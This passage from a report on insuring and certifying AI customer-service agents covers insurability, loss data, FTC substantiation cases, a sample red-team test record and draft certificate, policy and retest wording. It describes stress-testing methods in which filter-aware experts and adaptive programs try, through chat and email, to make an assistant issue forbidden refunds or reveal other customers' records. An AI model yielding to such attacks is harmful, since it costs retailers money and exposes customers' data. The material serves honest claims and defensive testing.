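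Leung and colleagues say that current products do not seem to price an agent's configuration directly, but accept that an insurer could make a safer configuration a condition of cover. They judge that losses from the trifecta meet two of their six tests of insurability, because the losses are bounded and independent between customers. They rate the other four tests as only partly met, including whether anyone can estimate the probability of a loss.

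CSIS is more pessimistic because it considers generative AI as a whole. It cites a 2025 Geneva Association assessment in which generative AI failed three of nine tests outright, on maximum possible loss, loss frequency and missing information. For a particular agent, a payment cap that the insurer has checked largely resolves the first problem, and checking the agent's permissions helps with the third. The insurer still can't learn from that check how often attackers will strike.

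Leung and colleagues are right that insurers should refuse to cover an agent with no enforced limit on losses until its design is safe, since nobody can set a sensible price when one successful jailbreak might cost $20,000 or $20 million. That seems too strict for agents with firm limits. An insurer could require a loss cap that it has tested, and then charge more for each additional ability the agent has. It would have to set those charges largely by judgement at first.

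### What the loss data can support

Insurers would normally correct such judgements using claims data. They track claims in a loss development triangle, a table that shows how the cost of each year's claims grows as late claims arrive and lawsuits end. Leung and colleagues found no published triangle for any of the AI products they studied. When they wrote in mid-2026, Armilla and AIUC had been selling their policies for less than two policy years. Munich Re has a longer record but does not publish losses for this line of insurance.

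Researchers have begun to use public incidents instead. A companion paper, *Coverage Without Casualties?*, matches the same 55 threats to 3,054 AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Leung and colleagues report that the amount of insurance on offer for a threat had little to do with how often it appeared in the incidents. For example, seven products publicly cover model drift, which appeared in no incidents, while only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

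Drift may still cause losses despite the zero recorded for it, because a model that slowly becomes less accurate rarely makes the news, while a fake video of a chief executive often does. Counts of public incidents also leave out how many systems could have failed. If incidents double while the number of agents triples, incidents per agent fall by a third.

Lawsuit counts have the same weakness. CSIS cites figures from the AI insurer Testudo showing that cumulative US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Use of generative AI also grew enormously, and many of the cases concern copyright, which a jailbreak test doesn't address.

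A single insurer would learn the frequency of claims slowly. To estimate it to within about 20%, with 95% confidence, the insurer needs (1.96 ÷ 0.20)², or about 96 independent claims. The insurer with 200 policies in the earlier example expects four claims a year, so it would need 24 years. By then the early claims would involve attacks and models that nobody uses any more. If 24 such insurers pooled their data, they could collect as many claims in one year.

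CSIS, a think tank, proposes pooling incident reports in a national database at NIST with two reporting tracks. The proposal is modeled on aviation's confidential reporting system, in which pilots and others describe mistakes and near misses. CSIS calls the database the cheapest of its four recommendations and says the others depend on it. To be useful for pricing, the database would need to record failed attacks and the number of agents in use, not only incidents and their losses.

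Researchers' reports could give insurers early warning of jailbreaks, but the channels for reporting them are poor. Gleave notes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the leading developers, and he finds that they listen but dispute how serious a jailbreak is and decide for themselves when to fix it. An insurer could therefore be covering products with a known weakness that neither it nor the policyholder has heard about.

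### Who pays for the largest losses

Better data would help insurers price ordinary losses. It would not give them the money to pay for a failure that hits thousands of customers together. Leung and colleagues compare several arrangements for such losses and expect them to appear roughly in this order:

| Arrangement | What would trigger payment | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual pool owned by its members | Members' claims from agreed kinds of AI incident | Suits only industries whose members face similar risks |
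| Reinsurance pool | Total claims from a named provider's failure | Hard to define which insurers and customers belong |
| Catastrophe bond | A measurable event, such as an outage at a provider | The payment may not match the actual losses |
| Government backstop | Official certification, plus total losses above a threshold | The greatest moral hazard, and hard to pass into law |

CSIS wants Congress to start preparing the last of these now, in stages. It bases the proposal on the Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents in the US. Reactor operators buy private insurance, and if one accident costs more than that insurance pays, all of them contribute to a shared fund. An AI version could require model developers to contribute, which would give each a reason to care about the others' safeguards. Leung and colleagues doubt that Congress will act soon, because no AI failure has yet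 caused losses widespread enough to force it to.

A backstop would also weaken the incentives that a premium creates. If the government paid all of the wholesaler's losses above $1 million a year, the insurer would charge about the same whether a new attack could cost $1.2 million or $4.8 million. The wholesaler would then have less reason to cap its agent's payments. Congress could limit the backstop to firms with verified caps. CSIS separately proposes that governments license independent organisations to check AI systems, and those organisations could verify the caps.

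## How to word a claim that the test can support

The vendor of the customer-service assistant wants to put "certified secure against jailbreaks" on its website. No test could support that claim. The wording gives no version, attacker or date, and Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. The vendor can make a narrower claim that is still useful to a buyer, but it needs the evidence before publishing anything.

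### What US law requires before the claim appears

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Its policy statement on advertising requires companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it (FTC, 1984). A company that writes "tests prove" must have at least the evidence those words suggest. For other claims, the evidence needed depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of gathering evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable.

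Companies also need evidence for any reasonable reading of their claims, including readings they did not intend. A buyer could reasonably take "secure against jailbreaks" to cover attacks the vendor has not tried, and 5,000 failed attempts with 50 published techniques do not support that reading.

Testing a claim after publishing it does not undo the violation, although the FTC may decide not to sue if the claim turns out to be true. Approval from an industry's own regulatory group "will not automatically shield a firm" either, and a private AI certificate would probably offer no more protection.

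The closest case to a jailbreak claim concerns IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software. In 2024, the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for its claim that nobody could trick its system with a photo or video. IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC, it had used images of about 100,000 people and created variants of them. A vendor that advertises 5,000 attacks could similarly mislead buyers if those attacks were variants of only 50 techniques.

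The FTC alleged that Evolv, which sells AI weapon scanners to schools, advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons, but one reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that an attacker then used to stab a student. School officials made the system more sensitive, which led to a 50% false alarm rate. An AI vendor that tightens a filter after a jailbreak faces the same trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms.

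The court order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars Evolv from making claims about "testing, or the results of any testing" without competent and reliable evidence. It also gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts, so a vendor that overstates a claim can lose sales it has already made.

Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, according to the National Law Review. The FTC later ordered Workado to stop advertising the accuracy of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence.

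The law also protects business customers. The FTC alleged that Cox Media Group and two marketing firms had misled small businesses about an AI advertising service, and it finalised orders requiring them to pay $930,000 in total (FTC, 2026). It separately charged the two marketing firms with supplying misleading sales material to Cox. A testing company that gave its clients a "jailbreak-proof" badge might face a similar charge.

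None of these cases concerned a jailbreak test, and they ended in settlements, so they do not establish how much testing a jailbreak claim needs. But the FTC stated in a draft policy from July 2026 that AI products are not exempt from Section 5, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. In September, the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026).

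### What to record before writing the claim

The FTC's order in *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* is a useful model. For every test behind its claims, IntelliVision must document the date, the results, the methods, the number of images and the number of different people in them. It must also document anything that "calls into question or contradicts the results", and keep the evidence for five years after it last makes the claim.

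A person who has to sign a jailbreak claim could proceed as follows:

1. Complete a record of the testing, including tests that went badly.
2. Write the conclusion using only facts in the record.
3. Add an expiry date and the events that would end the claim sooner.
4. Ask someone outside the sales team what the claim promises, and narrow it if their reading goes beyond the record.
5. Store the record and the logs with the signed claim.

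A buyer or underwriter can do this in reverse, asking for the record and checking each part of the claim against it.

Suppose the vendor hires an outside firm to attack version 4.3 of its assistant, which reads customers' emails and issues refunds. The testers find a problem, the vendor changes a filter, and the testers attack the repaired version with new attacks and the same budget. The record might read:

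| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and settings | Version 4.3.1, as configured for one retailer, with all filters on and the model's reasoning level set to medium |
| Tools and limits | Reads orders and emails; separate code limits refunds to $50 each and $500 a day |
| Harms tested | Revealing another customer's records (30 scenarios) and issuing forbidden refunds (30 scenarios) |
| Attackers' access | Customer accounts exempt from bans, and a full description of the filters |
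| Budget per version | Two experts for 40 hours each, plus a program making up to 800 queries per scenario |
| Methods | Adaptive attacks through chat and email, but not attachments |
| Grading | Refund logs, and a search of all answers for planted customer records; people also read 500 of the 20,000 answers that the search had cleared and found no missed disclosure |
| Failures | Version 4.3: forbidden refunds in 5 of 30 scenarios. Version 4.3.1: in 1 of 30. No records revealed by either |
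| Test dates | Version 4.3: 14 to 18 September 2026. Version 4.3.1: 5 to 9 October 2026 |
| Tester's interests | The vendor paid $80,000, whatever the result; the tester sells no insurance |

The reasoning level belongs in the record because Timm and colleagues note that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason more before answering. If the vendor tested at a high level and then lowered it to save money, customers would be using a system that is probably easier to jailbreak than the one tested.

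The grading entry should give the sample size as well as the error rate. By the rule of three, finding no mistakes in 500 answers is consistent with a miss rate of up to 0.6%, or 120 missed disclosures among the 20,000 answers. In Timm and colleagues' preliminary figures, the 95% confidence interval for the grader's miss rate in biology is wide, from about 24% to 47%, because the sample contained only 61 jailbreaks.

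The vendor does not have to publish all of this. FAR.AI removed operational details from its public report but offers the full version on request to governments, AI developers and established security researchers. The vendor could similarly publish a summary and show the underwriter the full record.

### Three versions of the claim

The certifier could replace "certified secure against jailbreaks" with this:

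> From 5 to 9 October 2026, Example Testing attacked version 4.3.1 of the assistant in the attached configuration. Two experts who knew how the filters worked spent 40 hours each, and an adaptive program made up to 800 queries per scenario. Using chat and email, they obtained another customer's records in none of 30 scenarios and a forbidden refund in one of 30. This meets our requirement of no disclosures and no more than two forbidden refunds. We did not test attachments, other harms or other configurations. This certificate expires on 9 January 2027, or earlier under the retest clause.

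The certificate includes the requirement, which version 4.3 would have failed, so that readers know what the assistant passed. The certifier should set that requirement before the test.

The certificate describes what happened in 30 scenarios and does not predict what will happen in others. If the scenarios were a random sample, attackers could still succeed in nearly one in ten similar scenarios, even though none of the 30 led to a disclosure. The certifier should not restate the result as "customer records are safe".

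A claim that gives the test's dates and budget is more useful than general praise. Anthropic reports that US government researchers tested Claude Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A buyer can do little with that phrase without knowing which attacks the researchers tried and for how long. Anthropic's statement that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 "at the time of writing" is easier to check, because a later discovery would not make it false.

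On an insurance application, the vendor needs to disclose more:

> As of 20 October 2026, the assistant's filters screen every chat message and the text of every customer email, but not attachments. Code outside the model limits refunds to $50 each and $500 a day per retailer. In the past twelve months we ran one internal test and commissioned two external ones. The external testers obtained forbidden refunds in 5 of 30 scenarios in September and, after a repair, in 1 of 30 in October. They did not obtain any other customer's records. We enclose all three reports. We asked our security, engineering and support teams and know of no other successful attack.

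This is the vendor's own statement, and the vendor can lose its cover if an answer is false, as the Travelers case showed. The application therefore includes the September failures and the March test, which the certificate can leave out because the certificate concerns only version 4.3.1. It also states which inputs the filters miss. The last sentence covers only what the vendor knows and explains how the vendor checked, because the vendor cannot know about every successful attack.

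A policy condition should cover only things the vendor can control:

> The policyholder will keep limits of $50 per refund and $500 per retailer per day in code outside the model, and will get the insurer's agreement before raising either. Within two working days of learning of a retest event, it will notify the insurer and lower the daily limit to $100. It may restore the limit once the assistant meets the certificate's requirement in a new test. A successful jailbreak does not by itself breach this condition. A breach removes cover only for losses the breach caused or increased.

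A condition that the assistant "will remain secure against jailbreaks" could remove the vendor's cover just when someone jailbreaks the assistant. The version above still protects the insurer. If a new test takes two weeks, attackers could take at most $1,400 in refunds from each retailer in that time instead of $7,000, which lowers the maximum across 50 retailers from $350,000 to $70,000. A lawyer would need to check the wording because the effect of breaching a policy condition depends on local law.

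### Expiry and retest clauses

The expiry date should run from the last day of testing. If the certifier took six weeks to issue a three-month certificate and counted from the issue date, the evidence would be four and a half months old by the end. The certificate also has to end early if the system, its users or the known attacks change. The clause might read:

> The certifier will suspend this certificate on the day it learns that:
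>
> - the vendor has changed the underlying model, a tool, a data source, a permission or a refund limit;
> - the vendor has changed a filter without rerunning the stored attacks, or a stored attack that used to fail now works;
> - the vendor has opened the assistant to a new group of users;
> - someone has obtained another customer's records through the assistant, or has published a jailbreak or prompt injection that works on its underlying model; or
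> - the vendor has missed a scheduled retest.
>
> The vendor will report any such event within two working days. The suspension ends when the assistant passes a new test of everything the event could have affected.

The second trigger lets the vendor update its filters daily without having the certificate suspended each time. The fourth is harder to word. Suspending the certificate for every published jailbreak might leave it suspended for much of the year, but waiting for a successful attack on this assistant would often be too late. This version requires evidence that the attack works on the same underlying model. If a quick test shows that the assistant's own filters stop the attack, the certifier could reasonably lift the suspension.

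The missed-retest trigger protects the certifier too. TRUSTe sold a privacy seal and promised to recertify participating companies every year. The FTC (2015) alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. A promise of regular retests is itself a claim that can mislead buyers, so a certifier should not offer quarterly tests unless it has the staff to run them.

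### One test, scheduled retests or continuous monitoring

The costs below are invented. Each expert test costs $40,000. Continuous monitoring here means running stored attacks every day, paying outsiders who report jailbreaks, and holding one expert test a year. Besides the test, it costs $100,000 for staff and $50,000 for rewards.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost | Average time to find a new weakness | What it misses |
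|---|---|---|---|
| One test a year | $40,000 | Six months, if the vendor tests again next year | Changes after the test |
| Quarterly tests | $160,000 | About six and a half weeks | Problems that come and go between tests, and attacks the testers do not think of |
| Continuous monitoring | $190,000 | About a day for stored attacks; unpredictable for new ones | New attacks that nobody reports |

The times for yearly and quarterly tests are based on the assumption that weaknesses appear at random times and that the next test always finds them. If each quarterly test had an independent 70% chance of finding a weakness, the average time before it was found would rise from 1.5 months to 2.8. That time would be longer still if the same testers kept missing the weakness for the same reason.

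Whether quarterly tests are worth the money depends partly on how many retailers share the assistant. At $500 a day, a thief who exploited a refund weakness until the next test would take an average of about $91,000 from one retailer with yearly tests, or $23,000 with quarterly ones. The three extra tests cost $120,000, which is more than they would save by catching one such weakness at one retailer. If the weakness affected all 50 retailers, finding it sooner would save up to $3.4 million. The saving would probably be smaller, because some retailers would notice the missing money first.

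Continuous testing, like a single test, covers only the attacks someone has thought of. If the vendor ran its original 5,000 attacks every day, it would make about 1.8 million attempts a year but still use only 50 techniques.

Continuous testing is still useful because it shortens the time a broken system stays certified. If an update lets an old attack work again, the vendor can find out the next day instead of months later. The certifier should describe the system as "tested daily against these attacks", not as "continuously secure".

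A reward programme can uncover attacks that are missing from the vendor's list, but it helps only if someone acts on the reports. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Nomad, which ran a service for moving crypto assets between networks, advertised itself as "security-first", but the FTC alleged that it had no process for receiving and addressing vulnerability reports.

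If nobody reports a jailbreak, it may be because few people looked for one. A thief who can use a jailbreak to steal $500 a day from each of 50 retailers may also prefer to do that than report it for a $1,000 reward. An underwriter should ask how many people have taken part in the bounty programme, what it pays and how quickly the vendor has fixed the jailbreaks reported so far.

### Warning signs

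Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that a vague description such as "the agent" usually means the vendor chose a convenient scope and the certificate does not cover what the buyer will use.

If a report says that testers found five problems and the vendor has resolved them all, the buyer should check whether anyone attacked the system again after the repair. According to the FTC, in June 2022 Nomad responded to a security audit by introducing inadequately tested code that contained a significant vulnerability, which hackers began exploiting on 1 August. The old result should stay in the record, marked as repaired.

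FAR.AI gave developers an unredacted report before publication so they could improve their safeguards. This helps security but makes the same attacks less useful in a later test. A buyer can ask the tester to write new scenarios the vendor has not seen. If attacks succeed in none of 30 old scenarios but in nine of 30 new ones of similar difficulty, the vendor has probably fitted its defences to the old test.

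An average score doesn't show how severe a failure was. If the assistant resists attack in 59 of 60 scenarios, its score is 98%, whether the one failure was a $50 refund or the release of every customer's records. The report should give separate results for each kind of harm and state the worst thing the testers got the assistant to do.

**The product has changed since the test.** ControlScan sold security seals that online shops displayed with a current date stamp. The FTC alleged that ControlScan reviewed none of the sites daily, reviewed some only weekly, and did no ongoing review of others. An AI certificate that shows today's date beside a product's name could mislead buyers in the same way. The certifier should show the tested version and the date of the last test, and the buyer should compare that version with the one now in use. ControlScan's settlement required it to tell the shops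 to take down their seals, so a certifier also needs a list of everyone displaying its badge.
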